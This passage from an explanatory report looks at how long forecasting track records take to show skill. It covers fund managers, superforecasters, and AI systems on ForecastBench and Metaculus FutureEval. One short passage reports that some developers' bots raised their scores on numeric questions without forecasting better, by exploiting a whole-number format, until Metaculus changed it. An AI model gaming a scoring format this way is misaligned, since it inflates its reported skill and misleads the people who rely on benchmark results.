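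Forecasting benchmarks can have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues report that half of the 6,402 questions in one count of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts. All of these questions followed one of two templates, one of which was whether a country would have more of some type of violent event over 30 days than its recent average. Some events also affect questions that seem unrelated. Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably affected almost every question of practical importance.

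Estimating the correlation requires several groups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are only a few groups, and no method can estimate from a single group how much results vary between groups. Similarly, a record that covers one election cannot show how much a forecaster's performance varies from one election to the next.

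### Checking a record while it is still growing

The formula for n also assumes that the number of questions is fixed beforehand and the difference is tested once. People who follow a live leaderboard check it repeatedly and may declare a winner as soon as the gap looks big enough. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the total risk rises well above 5%.

One solution is to measure evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, gave a series of events 90% and 60%. Suppose a gambler who doubts Ben starts with $1 and bets at the odds his forecasts imply. Her money is multiplied by 1.5 whenever an event happens and by 0.25 whenever one does not, which are the likelihood ratios between Anna and Ben. If Ben's 60% is correct, each bet multiplies her money on average by

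0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1,

so she cannot expect to make a profit, whenever she decides to stop. It follows that her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can look at her balance after every question, and if it reaches $20, she can reject Ben's forecasts with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. A running measure of evidence with this property is an e-process, and its value at a given moment is an e-value.

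Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, constructed e-processes for the more useful question of which forecaster has the better score on average. Their method does not assume that either forecaster is right or that the difference between them stays the same. It also produces a confidence sequence, a range for the average difference so far, updated after each question. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every update, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing it only at one moment chosen in advance. In a simulation with 10,000 questions, ordinary intervals excluded the true value at some point far more than 5% of the time, while the confidence sequences never did.

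Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better Brier score, by somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The e-value was 2,979, meaning that a gambler betting that the odds were the better forecaster would have turned $1 into $2,979.

The confidence sequence took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to settle in favor of the betting odds. The middle of its final range is about 0.0016, which is how much worse FiveThirtyEight would have scored if the odds were exactly right and its forecasts were off by 4 percentage points in every game. The formula for a single test gives about 4,800 games for a difference of that size. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but confidence sequences are also wider than ordinary intervals, so being able to check at any time generally means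 waiting longer for a clear result.

Baseball suits this method because one day's games usually finish before the next day's begin. Long-range forecasts overlap much more, with many still unresolved when the forecaster makes new ones. Choe and Ramdas offer versions of their tests for overlapping forecasts, but these are more conservative, and more powerful ones are still hard to find. The method also doesn't turn fifty questions about one election into fifty separate pieces of evidence.

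### From questions to years

The time needed to build a record depends on how many independent questions come up each year and how long they take to resolve:

years ≈ questions needed / questions per year + years until the last one resolves.

The table applies this to Hugo's errors of 10 and 5 points on questions with a true probability of 50%. The numbers of one-year and ten-year questions are only examples.

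| Type of question | Independent questions per year | Time to resolve | Years to detect a 10-point error | Years to detect a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball games | 2,500 | Hours | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Events in the next year | 100 | 1 year | 9 | 32 |
| Events in the next ten years | 20 | 10 years | 49 | 167 |
| US presidential elections | One every four years | Days | 3,136 | 12,544 |

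A forecaster could answer all 784 ten-year questions today and have a complete record in ten years instead of 49. But the questions would all be about the same decade, so a war or a financial crisis could affect many of the answers at once. Spreading the questions over several decades would make the answers more independent but bring back most of the delay.

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it takes to show forecasting skill. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who flips a coin. Telling good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite always had an 89% chance of winning, a forecaster who said 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than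 one who said 85%. Counting each state separately does not help much, because errors in different states tend to go in the same direction.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on election forecasts for *The Economist*, thinks this is too pessimistic. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects that Grimmer and colleagues compare forecasters with coin-flippers only on who won. Forecasters also predict the margin of victory, which contains much more information. Even a few elections can show that a model is better than a coin if it correctly predicts which will be landslides and which will be close. The results can also discredit very bad forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. But Gelman agrees that there will never be enough elections to choose between reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone.

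Investors face a similar problem with fund managers. A manager's information ratio is the average amount by which the fund beats its benchmark each year, divided by the standard deviation of that amount. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its own margin of uncertainty, is then roughly

t ≈ information ratio × √years.

A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. If a fund beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, its information ratio is 0.5, and t should reach 2 on average after (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years. About half of equally skilled managers would still fall short at that point. For an 80% chance of passing the test, t has to be about 2.8 on average, which takes 31 years.

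The same rule applies to forecasters, with questions in place of years. Grace's average lead over Hugo was 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is 0.1, so the rule gives (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784 questions.

### Writing questions in bulk

When there are too few questions to forecast, AI systems can help by writing more. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had them draft questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. Other agents rejected drafts that were vague, trivial or hard to resolve. Within a week, the agents had reduced about 14,000 drafts to 1,499 finished questions. AI agents then resolved these in January 2026. An expert who checked 100 of the answers disagreed with four and took 13 minutes per question. At that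 rate, resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

If the questions were independent, 1,499 would be plenty to detect a 10-point error but too few to detect a 5-point one. They were enough to separate some models clearly. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every random sample that Bosse and colleagues drew from the questions. They then tested whether Gemini 3 Pro did better when first given research and forecasts on several smaller questions. On a subset of 500 questions, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, but the improvement appeared in only 94% of random samples, so it is less certain.

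The number of independent questions was probably well below 1,499, because questions about different things can still depend on the same event. The set included 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 on oversight of Iran's nuclear programme, and a single agreement or attack could have settled many of them. Bosse and colleagues checked for near-duplicates, and an AI model rated 70% of the pairs it compared within the same topic as completely different, but even those pairs could depend on the same event.

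Some errors also affected the whole set of questions. Only 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would do what it had announced within three months almost always resolved "no". A generally sceptical model would have gained on many questions at once, and might lose that advantage in a period when institutions moved faster. Resampling the same questions cannot reveal this, because they all cover the same eleven weeks at the end of 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that no single election or crisis affects them all.

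Even if agents wrote 10,000 questions about the 2030s today, nobody could score the forecasts until the 2030s. Developers can quickly collect a large record on questions that resolve within three months, but how much evidence it provides about forecasts for the next decade depends on how similar the two tasks are.

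## Whether past performance predicts future performance in fund managers and human forecasters

People usually consult a track record to predict how someone will do next. A short record contains a lot of luck, and even one long enough to show skill may predict poorly, because skill can fade or stop producing good results. Persistence, the degree to which performance in one period predicts performance in the next, is weak among managers of share funds and much stronger among volunteers in large forecasting tournaments.

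### Regression to the mean

Suppose the average Brier score in a tournament is 0.25 and Kate scores 0.15. She is probably better than average, but she probably also had good luck, since lucky people are overrepresented among those with good scores. She can't count on the same luck next season, so her score will probably get worse even if her skill stays the same. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The best estimate of her true level is

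group mean + reliability × (her score − group mean).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, with luck making up the rest. If it is 0.4, the estimate for Kate is

0.25 + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.25) = 0.21.

She should expect to lose 60% of her lead. Someone who scored 0.35 should expect to improve to 0.29. If a project trained only its worst forecasters, their scores would therefore improve even if the training were useless.

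The formula comes from classical test theory, which treats each score as a true level plus random error. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) points out that the theory's assumptions are often unrealistic for forecasters, who choose their own questions and answer them at different times, so the scores need adjusting for difficulty. If the assumptions hold, reliability equals the correlation between the same people's scores on two equally long sets of questions. Doubling the number of questions raises a reliability of r to 2r / (1 + r), so 0.4 becomes 0.57. If Kate had scored 0.15 on twice as many questions, the estimate would be 0.19.

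Reliability also depends on how much skill varies within the group. If everyone is about equally skilled, luck accounts for most of the differences in their scores, however carefully the organisers measure them. The formula also requires skill to stay the same between periods, which is less likely for an AI system whose developer has since replaced the model.

### What happened to the best funds

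S&P Dow Jones Indices checks every year whether the best-performing American funds stay among the best. The year-end 2025 edition, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, covers actively managed funds, including those that later closed. The company sells indexes, which compete with active managers for money, so it benefits if investors believe choosing a manager is futile. But it publishes detailed tables that readers can use to check its conclusions.

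Of the 173 large-company share funds in the top quarter for 2023, 29% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 6.25% expected from luck alone. But none of the 164 funds in the top quarter for 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. Of the 334 funds in the top half for 2021, 4.5% stayed in the top half throughout, below the 6.25% expected from luck. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck rather than skill.

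The longer test is weaker evidence than it looks. A fund with no special skill has a 1 in 256 chance of staying in the top quarter for four more years, so an average of 0.6 of the 164 funds would stay there by luck, and about half the time none would. The 4.5% represents 15 funds, compared with about 21 expected by luck, and that difference could easily be chance. The rates for funds that specialised in small, medium-sized and mixed companies were each slightly above 6.25%.

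Another test compares 2016–2020 with 2021–2025. Only 39.6% of the large-company funds in the top half for the first period made the top half again, which Ganti and colleagues compare with the 50% they would expect from luck. But their figure counts a fund as a failure if it closed, merged or changed its investment style, and about a quarter of the earlier winners had done so. Of the winners that still had a ranking, 53% repeated, which is no worse than chance, though that figure is slightly too high because funds often close after bad results.

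The table makes the same adjustment for other types of fund. With no persistence, the last two columns should be roughly equal.

| Type of fund | Winners that repeated, out of all winners | Winners that repeated, out of those still ranked | Losers that became winners, out of those still ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 39.6% | 53% | 42% |
| Medium-sized companies | 6.4% | 11% | 83% |
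| Small companies | 14.7% | 20% | 82% |
| Mixed companies | 18.1% | 40% | 67% |
| High-yield bonds | 56.0% | 64% | 36% |

Even after the adjustment, the winners among small and medium-sized company funds did far worse than the losers. Neither skill nor independent luck would produce such a reversal. Large-company funds also reversed over shorter periods. Of the worst-performing quarter of large-company funds for 2020–2022, 49% reached the best-performing quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of the previous best quarter stayed there.

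A likely explanation is that funds with similar styles do well or badly together. Shares in fast-growing companies, for instance, fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered. Hundreds of funds may amount to only a few independent bets, like the fifty questions about one election. In the previous edition, 0% of top-quarter large-company funds stayed there for two more years, compared with 29% in this one. Similar styles could also explain this difference, since the managers' skill is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

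High-yield bond funds showed some persistence in performance. Of the 38 funds in the top quarter for the first five years, 18 stayed there for the next five, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. Skill may explain this, but so could lasting differences in fees or in how much risk the funds took.

### How skill can exist without persistent returns

Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), the classic study of the subject, examined American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. The best funds of one year tended to do better than others the next year. This was mostly because they happened to hold shares that had recently risen, which often keep rising for a while, and because some funds had lower costs than others. Most of the remaining persistence was among the worst funds, which continued to perform poorly.

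*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, 2010) compared funds' actual results from 1984 to 2006 with simulations in which no manager had any skill. Few managers appeared skilled enough to cover their funds' costs. Before costs, though, the best and worst results were more extreme than luck would explain, which suggests that some managers were more skilled than others.

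Jonathan Berk and Richard Green had already shown how managers could be skilled without their investors benefiting, in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their model, investors send money to managers with good records, and managers find it harder to beat the market as their funds grow. Suppose Leo would beat the market by 6 percentage points a year with a tiny fund, but loses 1 point of that advantage for every billion dollars he manages, because he runs out of good ideas and his own large trades move prices against him. He charges a fee of 1%. Investors keep adding money until nothing is left for them:

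6 − (billions of dollars) − 1 = 0,

which happens at $5 billion. Mia, who would start with an advantage of 3 points, reaches the same position at $2 billion. From then on, both funds merely match the market after fees. Leo is still the better manager, but the difference appears in his fees of $50 million a year, compared with Mia's $20 million, and not in his investors' returns.

If the model is right, returns would fail to persist whether managers were skilled or all guessing, so a lack of persistence isn't evidence for or against skill. In either case, past returns don't help an investor choose between Leo and Mia.

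### Forecasters who stayed accurate

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a four-year tournament on forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), about 2,800 people signed up, and Tetlock called the top sixty "superforecasters". The label depends on a cut-off, and the person ranked sixty-first was presumably about as good as the person ranked sixtieth.

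*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the selection worked. The project divided its volunteers into groups that forecast in different ways, and after each season it invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters. In most groups, volunteers stated probabilities and the project ranked them by Brier score. In the others, they traded in a prediction market with play money and were ranked by their earnings. Each season lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 questions that resolved. Superforecasters worked together in elite teams, although in the last season some traded alone in a market instead.

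*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, even though regression to the mean should have made them less accurate after their promotion.

The more strongly forecasters' scores correlate from one year to the next, the less top scorers should slip back toward the average. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters, from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. At that correlation, people chosen for their high scores should keep about two-thirds of their lead. The book also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. "Status" here presumably refers to their scores, because the project let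 them keep the title until they left or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report lower correlations between rankings in successive seasons, 0.37 and 0.44. These exclude everyone who became a superforecaster, which lowers the correlation by narrowing the range of skill. The 0.65 may overstate lasting skill, since the project gave its best forecasters advantages that helped them do well again. Atanasov and Himmelstein also split the questions of 515 active forecasters into random halves and found a correlation of 0.74. Both halves came from the same period, so this figure misses changes in effort or skill from year to year.

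The superforecasters' steady accuracy is hard to interpret because they received special treatment. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to training and to teams, and both improved accuracy. The training took less than an hour, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. If good teammates and extra motivation also improved the superforecasters' scores, this could have hidden regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues conclude that the project partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them.

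The final season helps separate the effect of selection from that of teamwork. The project ran two prediction markets on the same 136 questions, one with 122 superforecasters and the other with 404 ordinary forecasters, all trading alone. Atanasov and colleagues treated the market prices as forecasts and found that the superforecasters' prices had a 20% lower Brier score. Most of these superforecasters had traded in ordinary markets the season before, so they were newly promoted and had not come from an elite team. Among forecasters who worked in teams, the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a 23% lower score than the ordinary teams'. The superforecasters' advantage was therefore almost as large when they worked alone.

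Selection may not explain all of that 20%. Most of the ordinary forecasters in the final season were new to the project, so the superforecasters had more practice, and they may also have tried harder. Still, the crowd chosen by track record did better on new questions despite being less than a third the size of the other. Its advantage was mainly in discrimination, and in the team comparison both crowds had almost the same calibration error.

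*Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that scores in the first tournament barely correlated with scores in the second. But only nine people took part in both. With so few people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66, which includes the values from the Good Judgment Project.

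### When a record becomes more useful than a test

An organisation that needs good forecasters now could give applicants an intelligence test instead of waiting a season to see how they perform. Himmelstein and colleagues investigated how soon a track record identifies good forecasters better than such a test. They used a later IARPA tournament, in which 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions in 2018 and 547 paid online workers forecast 398 questions in 2019. Before starting, participants took tests of reasoning, numeracy, open-mindedness and political knowledge.

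Himmelstein and colleagues ordered the questions by when they resolved. After every 10 questions in 2018, and every 20 in 2019, they used the forecasters' records so far and test results to predict accuracy on a later set. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did in both years.

This does not mean that 20 results are enough to judge someone's accuracy. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts they had made, including updates, was the best early predictor of later accuracy. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session, so they differed less in how active they were, and among them past accuracy was the best predictor from the first check, at 20 questions. But when 20 questions had resolved in 2019, the average worker had made only nine forecasts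 on them.

A further test used records from the first 60 questions in 2018 and the first 150 in 2019 to predict accuracy on the final questions of each season. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy. The adjusted records account for when people made their forecasts and how well each question separated good forecasters from bad ones.

| Information used | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
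|---|---|---|
| Tests and background | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Simple record | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Adjusted record | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted record, tests and background | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once an adjusted record was available, adding the tests didn't help. But the tests were weak predictors, so the record did not have to be very good to beat them. That is why 20 questions can be enough to beat the tests, even though it takes hundreds to show that one forecaster is better than another. An organisation choosing fifty people from a thousand can benefit from a weak predictor, because many of its mistakes will cancel out. If it is choosing one person for an important job, it needs a longer record.

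### Why forecasters' records persist more than fund managers'

Part of the difference comes from what the records measure. In the Good Judgment Project, traders' rankings in ordinary prediction markets correlated at 0.25 and 0.18 between successive seasons, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for forecasters ranked by Brier score. The project had assigned people to these groups at random, so the gap probably doesn't reflect different types of people. Atanasov and colleagues had expected the gap because a single large bet can account for much of a trader's profit, while no single question can change an average Brier score much.

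Profits also depend on other people's mistakes. If every forecaster in a tournament copied Kate, her ranking would suffer but her Brier score would stay the same, because the score depends only on her probabilities and the outcomes. If every investor copied Leo's trades, prices would move until the trades stopped being profitable. Even if nobody copies him, new money from investors can eliminate his advantage, as in Berk and Green's model.

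Forecasters also build up evidence about their skill faster than fund managers do. The Good Judgment Project asked about a hundred questions a season, on subjects from elections to epidemics. A fund manager may make just as many decisions, but if those decisions all favour the same kind of company, one change in the market can determine the whole year's result. That is one reason it can take decades of returns to show that a manager is skilled.

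Frequent results may also help forecasters learn. Half of the tournament's questions were open for less than 82 days, and forecasters could see their scores, so they could soon find out whether they tended to be overconfident. Chang and colleagues found that practice also contributed to accuracy. A manager whose fund falls behind for a year can't easily tell whether the reasoning was bad or the market temporarily moved against it. Nobody has randomly assigned fund managers to quick and slow feedback, so it is uncertain how much this matters.

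Finally, the volunteers probably varied more in skill and effort than professional fund managers do. Some updated their forecasts constantly and others lost interest, whereas fund managers have come through years of competition for their jobs and work full-time. A narrower range of skill makes track records less reliable, even with the same amount of luck. For the same reason, a record good enough to pick superforecasters out of a crowd is much less useful for choosing between two superforecasters.

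## The live records of AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, and Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, regularly compare AI systems with expert human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. During 2026 the best AI systems nearly caught up with the experts in both. The remaining differences are so small that who appears to be ahead can depend on how each comparison is designed.

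### How ForecastBench works

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's code and data to work out how it scores forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and so on. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. The research group Epoch AI points out that no system's training data can contain the answers, because all the questions concern future events.

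The Institute assembles the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. It supplies the current market price for each market question, and that price is itself a forecast. The human forecasters saw these prices too. Entrants to the main leaderboard may also search the web, train their own models or combine several models.

Forecasters answer questions in different rounds, so their scores need adjusting for difficulty. For market questions, the Institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market scores 0.04. A system that forecast 90% scores 0.01, or −0.03 after the adjustment, and one that forecast 70% scores 0.09, or +0.05. A negative number means the system did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates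 their difficulty from how well the forecasters did on them. The overall result gives both types of question equal weight.

Since March 2026 the Institute has published its results as a Brier Index, on which 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect. For market questions, the formula is

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market score)).

The average market score covers all resolved market questions, so it changes as more of them resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the questions in the pool had become harder. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score had not changed. Comparing index scores from different dates is therefore misleading.

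### The parity claim of July 2026

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models. In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services.

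Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. Across all questions, the Institute tested whether Cassi's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry.

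A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. It does not mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate. After only fifty questions, even Hugo would usually have been "statistically indistinguishable" from Grace.

Showing that two forecasters are about equal requires deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger. ForecastBench is far from having enough data to do this on market questions. Dominus gives margins of error for Cassi's lead over the market and for the superforecasters' lead. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them could be anything from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. Both figures are larger than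 the superforecasters' entire lead over the market, which was 0.017.

The Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Its evidence that AI systems are ahead is stronger for dataset questions, on which 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. These questions mostly require looking up data and working out how often something has happened, which AI systems can do quickly and thoroughly.

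### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the Institute's announcement. It objects that the Institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a human baseline from July 2024. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made forecasts on one day that month, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The Institute had already acknowledged that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

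The superforecasters' older forecasts can still be compared with those of the AI systems, because each group was scored against market prices from its own time, which for the superforecasters was 2024. The comparison does assume that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard in both periods. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the price is close to 50%, so a different mix of questions could favour one side. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly changed their score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, but this correction cannot account for changes in the markets themselves. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because more people trade with AI, the newer systems faced a harder test than the superforecasters did.

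Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally part of their method. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the Institute compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. Both have a point. The human baseline benefits from combining many opinions but not from teamwork. (Cassi's system also combines several forecasts, so the commenter's objection applies less to it.)

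The Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, but its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Another complaint, from Good Judgment, is that such questions are little like the ones its clients ask. This limits what the scores can show about more unusual questions, but it does not make the scores wrong.

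The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had apparently not published any results from it by early December. Alexander's November post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cites the July announcement as evidence that AI systems match or beat top humans on ForecastBench.

### Comparing forecasts with the market price

A forecaster on ForecastBench can score well on market questions by repeating the market's price. Dominus calculated the score this would get and called it the "copier line". The table gives Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026.

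| Forecasts | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| The Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied with the question | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The Institute's test models would have done better by copying the price than by adding their own judgment to it. Without the price, they did little better than someone who always said 50%.

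Dominus then tested 527 entries that had at least fifty resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries would look better than the market by luck alone, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

Dominus overstates the result in describing the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were shown. The test used the benchmark's adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the price ten days later, and that price was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price shown). When Dominus used the price supplied with the question, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a copier. The finding that no entry beat the market also applies to the later price, which is harder to beat.

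Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the later price when tested separately, without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because other people had already singled them out. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute had used as its human benchmark from the beginning, but weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for coming top on many of the same questions.

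Many systems' forecasts stay close to the market's. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Two good forecasters will often agree, so a high correlation does not prove copying, but it leaves open how much the system adds. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, estimated that frontier models added close to nothing across 25 rounds, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round that included them. The preprint came out a month before the parity claim and concerns models in general, so a specialised system such as Cassi's could still add more.

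Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, partly because they gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. That is weak evidence, because the likelihood ratio between 100% and 92% is only 1.09 to 1. The Fed also makes only about eight such decisions a year.

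A system whose forecasts match the market's could still be valuable if it did as well without seeing a market price, since most questions have no market. ForecastBench's main leaderboard cannot show whether a system can do this, because systems receive the market price with the question.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In its tournaments, developers enter bots that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. Metaculus also recruits professional forecasters with excellent records on its platform to answer some of the questions.

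In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) analyses the Spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the ten professionals, combining each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. It chose the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. If it had used the shared questions, it would have tended to pick bots that had been lucky on exactly those questions. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

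100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. This is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column translates the average into how much probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, relative to the professionals.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability given to the outcome |
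|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The Summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value and is wider than the Spring interval, so the Summer result is weaker evidence of equality even though the gap was smaller. Luck could easily have produced the change between the two seasons.

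The interval also included zero in the fourth quarter of 2024, but the professionals won clearly in each of the next two seasons, which is a reason not to read too much into such results. The evidence that bots have improved is much stronger than the evidence that they have caught up with the professionals, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 do not overlap. In July 2026 Good Judgment was still citing the professionals' "large margin" in Metaculus's competitions, but Metaculus did not publish its detailed Spring analysis until September.

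Individual professionals remained ahead of individual bots. In Spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in Summer four did. The best ten bots combined scored near zero, which put them level with the professionals as a team. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the Summer tournament scored −12.08. The result for the best ten bots together is not a track record for any one of them or for an ordinary chatbot, so anyone relying on these results needs to know which system they are using.

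The bots' scores also varied by type of question. In Spring, they did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numeric ones (+3.47), but Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Some developers also raised their bots' scores on numeric questions without forecasting better. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft, their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which was impractical for people using the website's controls. Metaculus changed the format of these questions when it noticed.

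### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In Spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, the bot laertes was leading the Summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Fall Cup is scheduled to run until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

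With only fifty questions, the winner may not be the best forecaster, as in Aldous's simulated tournaments. Placings also changed a lot between seasons. Alexander found that only two of the people in the Spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the Summer Cup. Two bots from the Spring top ten were also there, but another had fallen to about fortieth.

A bot's rank also depends on which forecasters it is compared with. A bot that Metaculus built from Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the Spring Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants, putting it in the top 3%. But Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that only 54 of the forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and that the bot also ranked 33rd among these, in the bottom half.

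### Trading profits as a record

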